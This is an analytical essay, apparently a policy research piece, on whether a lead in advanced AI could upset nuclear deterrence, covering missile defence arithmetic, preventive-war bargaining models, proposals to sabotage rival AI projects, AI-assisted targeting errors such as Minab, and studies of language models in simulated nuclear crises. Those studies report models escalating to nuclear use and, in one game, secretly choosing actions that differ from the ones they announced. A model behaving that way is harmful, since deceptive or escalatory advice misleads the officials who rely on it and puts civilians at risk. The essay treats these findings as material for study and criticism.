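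Wright tests a proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton for up to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kg each. The defence needs about 45 seconds after launch to detect a missile and work out where to aim. With the satellites in groups of five, an interceptor might then have to travel 955 km in 130 seconds, which would take enough propellant to bring each satellite's weight to nearly 20 tonnes. Spacing the satellites evenly cuts the weight to about 855 kg, but leaves some areas with only one interceptor in range. Giving commanders 30 seconds to decide whether to fire would raise that weight to almost 2.5 tonnes.

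Better software can't remove the need for propellant, but a large enough economy could build more satellites. The orbiting interceptors account for more than 60% of the budget office's total of nearly $1.2 trillion over 20 years. If costs rose in proportion, engaging 300 missiles at once would take 234,000 interceptors and cost about $21 trillion, or about $1 trillion a year. That is roughly what the United States now spends on its entire military. An economy ten times the size of the current US economy could afford it fairly easily.

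The rival could then build more missiles. But if each missile costs the rival $1 million to build and the leader $78 million to counter, a leader with an economy 100 times as large could still keep up. Under these assumptions, the hundredfold gap in Sytsma's simulations could threaten nuclear deterrence. This is the most plausible way I can think of for economic growth alone to change the nuclear balance.

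Some of the rival's other responses are harder to overcome by spending more. According to US Defense Department studies cited by Wright, missiles could be built to finish burning in under a minute. The defence would then have less than 15 seconds left after working out where to aim, and no realistic number of satellites would be close enough. The rival could also use cheap short-range missiles to shoot down the few satellites in its path just before it launched.

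Interceptors that hit warheads later in flight have more time, but decoys are a problem because in space a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. With Aschenbrenner's thousands of interceptors per missile, a defender might partly solve this by shooting at the decoys too. None of these systems would stop a torpedo or a smuggled bomb. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the budget office concluded a full-scale attack by a major power could overwhelm the system whose cost it estimated.

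### What wealth can do while deterrence holds

A much richer state can also win allies with aid, protection and access to its AI, and build far larger conventional forces. It can refuse to sell chips or machinery to its rival, or sell it services that would be painful to lose.

Fearon argues that a nuclear power can respond to any kind of coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war if the matter is important enough. This is convincing for an invasion, but it is harder to believe that a government would threaten nuclear war because a foreign company had switched off its AI service. Nuclear weapons therefore probably protect a country's territory better than its prosperity.

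The Suez crisis of 1956 shows that economic pressure can work on a nuclear power. Britain had tested its first atomic bomb four years earlier. After it invaded Egypt along with France and Israel, the United States refused to support the pound and blocked Britain's access to emergency loans. Britain withdrew its troops by the end of the year. But Britain was an ally that depended on American finance, and its survival was not at stake.

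Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns have an "extremely mixed" record against hostile nuclear powers, and he thought even that description was generous. That mixed record fits Fearon's auction, since economic pressure might persuade a rival to abandon a foreign adventure but is much less likely to make it disarm or accept a new government. A rival that expects such pressure can also avoid becoming dependent, as China is trying to do by making its own chips and models.

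However, the leader might not need its rival to obey. In Forethought's scenario, a country that outgrew everyone else could fill the best orbits, set technical standards and attract most potential allies. A rival with 1% of world output would have very little say in anything beyond its borders, even if its nuclear missiles still protected it. This falls short of Bostrom's complete world domination, because the rival could still deter an invasion.

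### The United States from 1945 to 1949

The United States once had both kinds of lead. Between August 1945 and the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, it had the world's only nuclear weapons. It also made close to half of the world's manufactured goods, because World War II had wrecked most other industrial countries.

The United States did not get its way with the Soviet Union. The Soviets rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, helped communists take power across eastern Europe, and blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. The United States sent bombers to Britain, the same type that had attacked Hiroshima, but the blockade lasted another ten months, during which the Western allies flew food and coal into the city.

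American wealth achieved more, mainly with countries willing to accept it. The Marshall Plan gave western Europe about $13 billion from 1948, roughly 5% of one year's American output, and helped tie those countries to the United States. Washington could also threaten to withdraw aid, and that threat helped push the Netherlands to accept Indonesia's independence in 1949. The Soviet Union turned the plan down and made Poland and Czechoslovakia do the same, so the United States could not put that kind of pressure on any of the three.

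Winter-Levy attributes American restraint during its nuclear monopoly partly to politics. Leaders thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. The monopoly also gave the United States a limited military advantage. It had only about nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in response to an attack. A state that led in AGI and had automated factories might build a new weapon in quantity much sooner than the United States did.

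The case can't show whether a lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent, because the Soviet Union didn't have one yet. In that respect, the United States had an easier task than a leader in AGI would have against China or Russia, but it still couldn't dictate to its main rival. It also had less time than it expected. In 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one almost four years before then.

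## Whether a rival would attack to stop a lead

During its nuclear monopoly, the United States could have bombed the Soviet atomic programme. A few prominent Americans proposed doing so, but no president did. A state that fell behind in AGI could likewise attack the leader's programme before the lead grew too large, though it would be acting from a weaker position. This would be a preventive attack, one that a state makes because it expects to be weaker later. A rival might attack even if the leader were not building weapons and was ahead only in the economy or in science. Forethought's scenario and Sytsma's simulations can't test this because both leave out war.

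### Why a rising state can't promise restraint

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is nearly always a deal that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explains why states sometimes fail to reach one. They may hide how strong or determined they are. They may also face a commitment problem, meaning they can't trust each other to keep a deal because nobody will enforce it, even if each side understands the other's motives perfectly.

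A rising state may sincerely promise not to use its future strength, but once it is stronger it can demand better terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that commitment problems lead to war when power shifts greatly in a short time. The shift can come from faster economic growth as well as arms.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, such as the income from a disputed region. The declining state values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, so receiving 1 every year is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the states fight, the winner keeps the whole income for good, and each side bears a cost of 0.2 a year. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth:

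0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 3

Now suppose that its chance will fall to 40% next year. Fighting would then be worth only 2, and the rising state would have no reason to offer more than that. The most the rising state can offer this year is the whole income, so waiting is worth at most:

1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

The declining state does better by fighting now, even though a lasting deal would be better for both. If the declining state received 0.35 a year for good, it would have 3.5 and the rising state would have 6.5, compared with 3 from war. But after a year, the rising state could cut the payment to 0.2, and the declining state would have to accept it.

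| Chance of winning next year | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 3 | 3.52 |
| 45% | 3 | 3.25 |
| 40% | 3 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 3 | 1.9 |

Fighting becomes the declining state's better choice if its chance of winning next year is below about 42%. If the fall from 50% to 40% took five years at an even pace, the state would never do better by fighting. A new missile, faster research and larger factories would all have the same effect if they reduced the state's chance of winning equally fast.

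For example, suppose that two states start with equal output and that each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined output. The leader's economy would have to grow about 37% more than its rival's in one year to make the rival want to fight. Growth of 30% would not quite be enough, even if the rival's economy did not grow at all. Binder's automated economy, which doubles in about a year, would easily exceed the threshold. Tying the chance of winning directly to output is crude, because turning output into armed forces takes time, and that delay would make the shift in power more gradual.

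Powell points out that a state may also prefer to fight if paying for deterrence year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A long AI arms race could give a state this reason to attack even if neither side ever made a sudden gain.

Weapons can create a separate commitment problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Similarly, no peaceful deal between two states can hold if striking first improves a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of what is at stake. If striking first raises that chance from 40% to 70%, the combined costs must be at least 30% of what is at stake to keep the peace. Economic growth doesn't create a first-strike advantage by itself, so the economic route avoids this cause of war.

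### What nuclear weapons change

If the cost of war in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.4 a year, fighting now is worth only 1. The declining state could get the same amount by taking the whole income this year and nothing afterwards. At any higher cost, war would not be worthwhile even if the state's chance of winning were about to drop suddenly to zero. A nuclear war would cost far more. At a cost of 5 a year, fighting is worth −45, whereas giving up the income for good is worth 0.

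This removes the incentive for an all-out attack, provided the declining state would lose only the income by giving in. A government that expected the leader to disarm or overthrow it might think that outcome much worse than 0. The calculation also assumes that any attack leads to nuclear war. In June 2025, Ukraine used smuggled drones to strike bombers at airfields deep inside Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so the strike is weak evidence of what a state would risk in peacetime. But it suggests that a large nuclear arsenal won't deter every attack on something valuable.

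### Gradual, abrupt and uneven gains

Pruet and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. In their scenario, the leading nation can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other nation is permanently behind and can either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If AI improves gradually as the leader spends more on it, the follower would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If AI quickly gives a decisive advantage, the follower has a much stronger reason to attack. In both cases, the leader wants to keep its lead because AI is useful even without a military threat, which could make it reluctant to accept parity.

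They also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily good in a few fields such as cybersecurity, but their scenario doesn't cover it. I expect such a lead, if sudden, to frighten a rival less than a general one, because the rival would still have its missiles and factories. But if the rival were the one with excellent cyber abilities, it would have an easy way to sabotage the leader.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with long delays while people test discoveries and manufacture products. If so, no state would gain complete dominance in a single moment.

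This is plausible, but the number of steps in a year matters more than the size of each one. A thousand small improvements in one year could shift power as much as one breakthrough. Mazarr's conclusion therefore depends on long delays, which seem more likely for factories and armed forces than for software.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, assumes that states will want to stop a rival from gaining sole control of superintelligence. It proposes to turn this into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. States would threaten to disable any project that seemed likely to give one of them dominance. They could start by covertly sabotaging training runs and go as far as physically attacking data centres. If every state expected this, none would try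 for dominance.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal and argue that such sabotage is feasible. Frontier AI needs data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily built underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and their supply of chips is fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that fully autonomous AI research, which they call "intelligence recursion", should trigger sabotage. They also want states to discuss their thresholds, agree on escalation steps and verify what happens in each other's data centres.

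Critics doubt that the threat would work:

- **The threshold is unclear.** Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is an obvious red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise finds that the proposal fails to meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clear red line and a credible threat.
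- **The threat may not be credible.** Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also rarely be good enough to justify starting a war.
- **The punishment may be too small.** Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state which stops its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. It might as well carry on and hope to succeed.

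Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. For example, nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never specified exactly how it would respond. They also say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur, since its purpose is to stop a project rather than to punish an attack. A state that continued its project anyway would still have to spend money and time protecting it, which would slow it down.

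The comparison with the power grid is weak because a state can easily avoid attacking a grid, while AI companies are moving towards autonomous research for commercial reasons. AI already does about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development autonomously, and there is no obvious percentage at which a foreign government should act. Anonymous sabotage is also risky, because a government whose data centre failed would probably guess who was responsible and might guess wrong.

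Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that MAIM would not make the world more dangerous, because rivals would have reasons to sabotage a project that threatened them even if no one had proposed the doctrine. But they also advise states not to protect their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. That restraint could reassure a rival that its threat of sabotage still works, but it would also make an attack based on a false alarm more likely to succeed.

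The example shows why limited sabotage could tempt a state that would never choose war. If sabotage delayed the fall from 50% to 40% by a year, the declining state's position next year would be worth 3 instead of 2, a gain worth 0.9 today. If the state would lose 50 in a nuclear war, that gain would outweigh a 1% chance of starting one but not a 2% chance. A government would have to estimate the risk to within about a percentage point, and I doubt anyone could.

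Threatening to retaliate in kind might not do much to deter a state that is losing the AI race. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that such a state might welcome damage to both sides' programmes, like a chess player who gives up a rook for a queen. Mueller expects nuclear and conventional forces to discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure. A small enough attack would carry little risk of a nuclear response, but neither side can be sure how small it must be.

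### What leaders believe and what they can see

Mueller argues that the danger of a preventive attack depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. Even if Fearon is right that AGI won't make a disarming strike possible, a government that believes it will might still attack. A government could also fail to act on a real danger because it didn't believe the danger existed.

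China's leaders may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that they might let the United States reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and expect to put them to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy research that China hoped to copy. Mazarr adds that, by most reports, Chinese experts don't expect to face a profound strategic disadvantage soon. The state in the lead might also attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider wars that states start to secure AGI's advantages for themselves, as well as wars to deny those advantages to a rival.

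Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. But companies seeking investment often have good reason to exaggerate it. When someone tells American investors or legislators that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others, Chinese officials hear it too.

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the most dangerous time will be before AGI, when states are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race could therefore be safer, as long as rivals could follow each other's progress through test results and the scale of training. AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would interpret their actions. Kreps acknowledges that an open state could be at a disadvantage against a secretive one.

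Powell's account of the 1930s is a problem for this argument. Britain made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and went to war once it was more confident that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. Similarly, if AGI were about to give one state a decisive advantage, clear evidence of this could make an attack more likely. Transparency would help most if rivals had been overestimating the leader.

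Even a state that wants to correct a rival's mistake may be unable to. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, so they refused to compromise. The Japanese had better information and thought they had about a 50% chance of winning if they attacked at once. Fearon explains that Russia would not have believed Japan if it had merely announced these odds, and that Japan could have ruined its war plan by revealing it. A company with a secret model has a similar problem, because proving what the model can do might help others copy it.

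### Whether a civilian programme would reassure a rival

Hendrycks and Khoja say Russia would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The commitment problem would remain even if Russia believed the promise was sincere. In the example, the declining state attacks because the other state will be stronger next year, whatever that state intends today. A civilian programme that made the leader's economy several times larger would create the same fear.

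A rival could use satellites to watch data centres and power stations being built, and could get further clues from chip shipments and published test results. This evidence indicates how much AI a country can run, but not what the AI is for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warn that a visible commercial programme could hide military work and so make a rival more suspicious.

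An industrial lead would build up slowly, giving the rival time to attack or catch up, and it would present many more targets than a research lead. A research lead might stay hidden until it was too late to attack, so a nervous government might act on weak evidence.

To reassure a rival, the leader must make a commitment that will still bind it once it has become stronger. In the example, the rising state could keep the peace by handing over all of this year's income and then guaranteeing the declining state about 0.222 a year, instead of the 0.2 it could otherwise expect. The extra payment is small, but the rising state must be unable to withdraw it later. Mueller favours benefits that continue only while both sides behave well, which might include joint development of AI or exchanges of technology. But shared technology could also make the rival better at attacking.

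Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that such promises would not be enough and relies mainly on resilience, with each country spreading out and protecting its AI infrastructure, improving its cybersecurity, and keeping the ability to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, along with ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to avoid disaster however AGI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

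Relying on resilience requires less trust in a rival than relying on a promise. If a state can counter its rival's new weapons, its own chance of winning falls more slowly, so it has less reason to attack. The effect is less clear when the leader protects its own programme. An attack is less likely to succeed once the protection is in place, so a rival already considering one might attack before then.

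### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 shows that economic pressure can lead to war. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and soon cut off its oil. Japan had been buying about 80% of its oil from the United States and had reserves for two years at most. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from Indochina and China before normal trade resumed. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December and then seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

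Japanese planners also expected their navy's strength to fall from about 70% of the American navy's in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944, because the United States was building so many ships. Japan's leaders knew they would probably lose a long war against an economy more than five times as large, but they thought their chances would never be better. Mueller cites Japan as a case of "strategic desperation" and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders would feel similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

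Japan fits the commitment problem imperfectly. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes it as a weak but rising state, and the models of Fearon and Powell predict that such a state would avoid war and wait to become stronger. Whether Japan was rising depends on the period, since it had grown quickly for decades but its navy was about to fall behind the American fleet. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to cripple the Pacific fleet for long enough to seize oil and other resources. It was not trying to stop American economic growth, because it had no means of destroying American industry.

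The United States and Japan had no nuclear weapons in 1941, and Japan was already fighting a large war in China. The United States had also deliberately cut off something the Japanese armed forces could not do without, as well as growing faster than Japan. The closest parallel in AI would therefore be a leader that tried to keep its rival from getting chips, machinery or advanced models. Davidson's route to outgrowing the world requires this kind of exclusion, and the American chip restrictions of November 2026 are a mild form of it.

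But a country needs new chips less urgently than it needs oil. Ships stop when they run out of fuel, while a country can keep using its existing chips for years. China also makes some of its own chips, has a much larger economy relative to the United States than Japan had, and can rely on nuclear weapons to protect its territory. It is therefore under much less pressure to attack than Japan was. That could change if its leaders came to believe that their country's survival depended on computing power they could no longer obtain.

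## Escalation risks that come with weapons applications

A state that gained a lead in research or industry quickly enough could provoke a preventive attack even if it built no new weapons. Putting AGI into weapons and command systems could also start a war that neither government wanted, or make a small war much larger, even if the balance of power were not changing.

### Less time to decide

AI already lets armed forces choose targets much faster. In the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the US military relied on the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and drafted attack plans. *AI and the Risks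 of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that commanders used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Pruet and colleagues point out that speed can be dangerous because a government has less reason to strike first or escalate when it thinks it has time to respond. Time also lets leaders change their minds. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, by his own account ten minutes before it was due. If the military had been able to carry out the strike within a minute of his approval, he could not have stopped it.

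But AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need 15 minutes to check whether the warning is real. If AI cuts the check to five minutes, the president has 25 minutes to decide instead of 15. The effect on escalation risk depends on whether governments use the extra time to think or act sooner, and a government that expects its rival to act sooner may feel it has to do the same.

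Research and industrial systems mostly don't share this risk. A laboratory's discovery or a new factory may alarm a rival, but it rarely forces the rival to respond within minutes.

### Software with authority to use force

In *Humanity's Last Order*, the military historian James Lacey (2026) predicts that once AGI exists, competition will push people out of decisions about the use of force, because any military that insists on human approval or even supervision will lose. He says Maven made targeting five times as fast, and that adding Claude made it ten times faster again. If he is right, each side would have a reason to delegate the use of force to AI because it expected the other to do so.

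The war in Iran gives this prediction only limited support. By July, the head of US Central Command had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Yet *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes Iran as still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Lacey could reply that speed would matter more against an enemy with comparable AI, but no war has tested that yet.

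People can also lose control without anyone deciding to remove them. Lacey cites reports that Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected militants, produced names so quickly early in the Gaza war that commanders had only 20 seconds to consider each one. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Maven which says the American system can now handle 5,000 targets a day, or one every 17 seconds. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if 100 officers shared the work around the clock, each would have almost half an hour per target.

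The officers may still not use that half hour well, because people tend to trust a machine's recommendation too much, especially when it comes with precise coordinates and a confident explanation. Kane and Chaudhry also criticise a Pentagon rule that requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time to learn how each model fails.

Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use these weapons. AI could still shape such a decision by writing the assessments and options that a leader sees.

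Companies delegate important decisions to AI too, and a research system can also act against its operators' wishes. But a research system would have to hack into a weapon or build one before it could use force, while an armed system already has one.

### Weapons that threaten nuclear forces

A government that thinks its nuclear forces are vulnerable may be tempted to attack preemptively if it believes its rival is about to strike. This is a risk even if no disarming strike would actually work.

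Suppose a government puts the harm from being struck first at 100, and the harm from a war it starts itself at 80, because it would destroy some of the enemy's weapons. If it waits, it suffers harm only if the enemy attacks, so it does better by striking first only if it thinks the chance of an imminent attack is above 80%. If a new weapon made its first strike more effective and cut the harm from starting the war to 40, that threshold would fall to 40%. Its rival knows this, and so has more reason to fear an attack and to strike first itself. Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

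Pruet and colleagues think such fears could arise from advances such as sensors that find missile submarines and the ability to break a rival's codes. A state that could read and forge military messages might send false ones, and its rival might stop trusting real ones.

Warning systems can give false alarms even when nobody interferes with them. In September 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Software that automatically launched a retaliatory strike on such a warning would have started a nuclear war.

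Civilian research also carries some of this risk. Work on superconductors could lead to better submarine detectors, and work in pure mathematics could lead to a way to break codes. A rival might feel threatened as soon as it learned of such a discovery, although the leading state would still need weapons to attack any targets it found.

### Automated systems facing each other

Two programs that each follow a sensible rule can produce an absurd result together. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.998 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and one passed $23 million before anyone noticed.

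Opposing weapons systems could do something similar. If one side's software answered each attack with 27% more force and the other side's responded with roughly equal force, the level of violence would double about every three exchanges. Governments would have about three days to notice and negotiate before it doubled if commanders approved one exchange a day, but only about three minutes if the software carried out one every minute.

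Civilian systems share this risk, since trading programs have caused sudden falls in share prices. But a stock exchange can halt trading and cancel some trades. Two armies at war have no one to halt them, and neither can test its software against the other's beforehand because both keep their rules secret. The danger is still theoretical, since there is no well-documented case of opposing automated weapons escalating a war in this way.

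### Minab and other targeting errors

Errors in AI-assisted targeting have already occurred. On the first day of the war in Iran, missiles that were almost certainly American hit a girls' primary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

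Reports agree that the Americans were using old information. Just Security describes a preliminary US inquiry that traced the error to outdated target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school stood beside an Iranian naval base, and satellite images showed that walls and a separate entrance had been added.

The reports disagree about how much AI contributed:

- Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people who worked from the outdated data.
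- Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says an internal Pentagon investigation blamed old intelligence, late updates of satellite images and too much trust in AI.
- Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check the intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's own targeting software contained such alerts.
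- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision.

These accounts could all be true. An old database might have listed the building as military, the software might have passed the listing on, and people in a hurry might have approved it. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so it isn't established that AI misidentified the school.

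Armed forces made deadly errors before they had AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. AI's effect on the number of errors depends on both the error rate and the number of strikes. If Maven made targeting five times as fast and planners used all of that speed to attack more targets, the error rate would have to fall by 80% to keep the number of errors per day the same.

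Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such errors often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI could make them happen faster. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticizes the lack of an American rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave harm to civilians.

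A 2019 strike in Syria shows how an error can happen even when the AI detects something correctly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven spotted a vehicle that people had missed near a raid on the leader of Islamic State. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third, an olive-press worker named Barakat, lost his right arm. He says the men were civilians on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

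None of these errors started a war, and the one at Minab occurred during a war that was already under way. A similar mistake during a tense peace could be more dangerous, because the victims' government might take it for the start of an attack. Accidents in laboratories and factories can also kill people, but the operators can usually halt the work, and other governments are less likely to treat such accidents as acts of war.

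### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied how AI might behave in a crisis by asking language models to play national leaders or advise them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight simulated nations interacted for 14 turns. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

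Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a more elaborate game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

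At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Nuclear threats rarely worked, since the other side de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulated games. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases came from a rule that represented accidents by sometimes replacing a player's action with a more extreme one, although some of Payne's footnotes describe these cases as GPT-5.2's own choices. The opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

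GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. This fits the worry about having less time to decide, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, got much less alarming results. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team gave versions of each to eight models. Each model answered every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, but each model chose to use them less than 2% of the time.

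The two experiments' results differ partly because they counted different things. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. For 95% of games to include it, the chance would have to be about 9% per decision. The models in Payne's games therefore had more opportunities to use nuclear weapons, but they were probably also more willing to use them.

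The models had reasons to act this way in the game. Some scenarios included warnings that a model's opportunity might not come again, or that it would lose its allies if it backed down. Every game also ended with a winner, whereas a real government might welcome a draw. A model that plays a leader in such a game may choose differently when a real official asks it for advice.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much a prompt's wording can affect a model's advice about using nuclear weapons. Nine models advised a country that could win immediately by launching a nuclear attack on an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93%. GPT-5.2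 recommended a launch at least 93% of the time in every language and scenario. But the prompt presented the task as a board game and never mentioned civilians, so these rates are weak evidence about the advice models would give in a real crisis.

Inconsistent answers are a more practical problem for an adviser. In the CSIS experiment, the models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

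Human advisers also disagree, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that nobody has a method for verifying that a model won't escalate catastrophically. The experiments are a good reason not to rely on a model's restraint, but they can't show how often a model would lead a real government into war.

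### How military AI could calm a crisis

Some military uses of AI could make war less likely. Better sensors and analysis would help a government tell a rival's military exercise from preparations for an attack. Pruet and colleagues note that poor awareness can make a state fear threats and strike first, which is one reason arms control agreements have included transparency measures.

Better warning systems would also reduce false alarms, although each one might become more convincing. Suppose that during a crisis the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm one day in 1,000. About 9% of its alarms would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about half of all alarms would be real, so leaders would have more reason to believe each one. A mistaken launch would still become less likely unless leaders became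 at least ten times as likely to act on each false alarm.

Precision could reduce the risk of escalation by preventing some of the deaths that make governments want revenge. However, Shabibi examined how Maven was introduced in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Software could help prevent such harm. For example, it could have compared old and new images of the Minab school and detected the new walls. But if CNN's sources are right, officials ignored warnings that the intelligence was old. Lewis says armed forces don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

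Uncrewed weapons can also make restraint easier. When Trump called off the strike on Iran in 2019, he said killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed drone. But a government that risks no soldiers may be more willing to start a war. Several of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared that AI would make war less politically damaging and make "riskless warfare" seem normal.

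The strongest argument that AI could be stabilising is that it could strengthen defence. Large numbers of cheap drones could inflict enough losses on an invader to deter an invasion, and AI that repairs flaws in a country's command networks would protect them without threatening anyone else's. Missile defence is more ambiguous. A system too small to stop a full attack could still stop the few missiles a rival had left after a first strike, so the rival might see it as preparation for such a strike.

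### Which risks are specific to weapons

The mechanisms differ in how much they depend on using AI for war:

| Source of the risk | Examples | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Software with authority to use force; errors that kill and may provoke retaliation; weapons that reward a first strike | Human approval with enough time to check; limits on weapons aimed at nuclear forces |
| Capabilities that civilian systems share | Discoveries that expose submarines or break codes; unexpected interactions between programs; too much trust in AI advice | Testing, protection of nuclear forces, and ways to shut systems down |
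| Speed alone | Too little time to interpret an attack or cancel a response; a sudden shift in power that tempts a rival to attack | Deliberate delays, direct contact between governments, and slower deployment |

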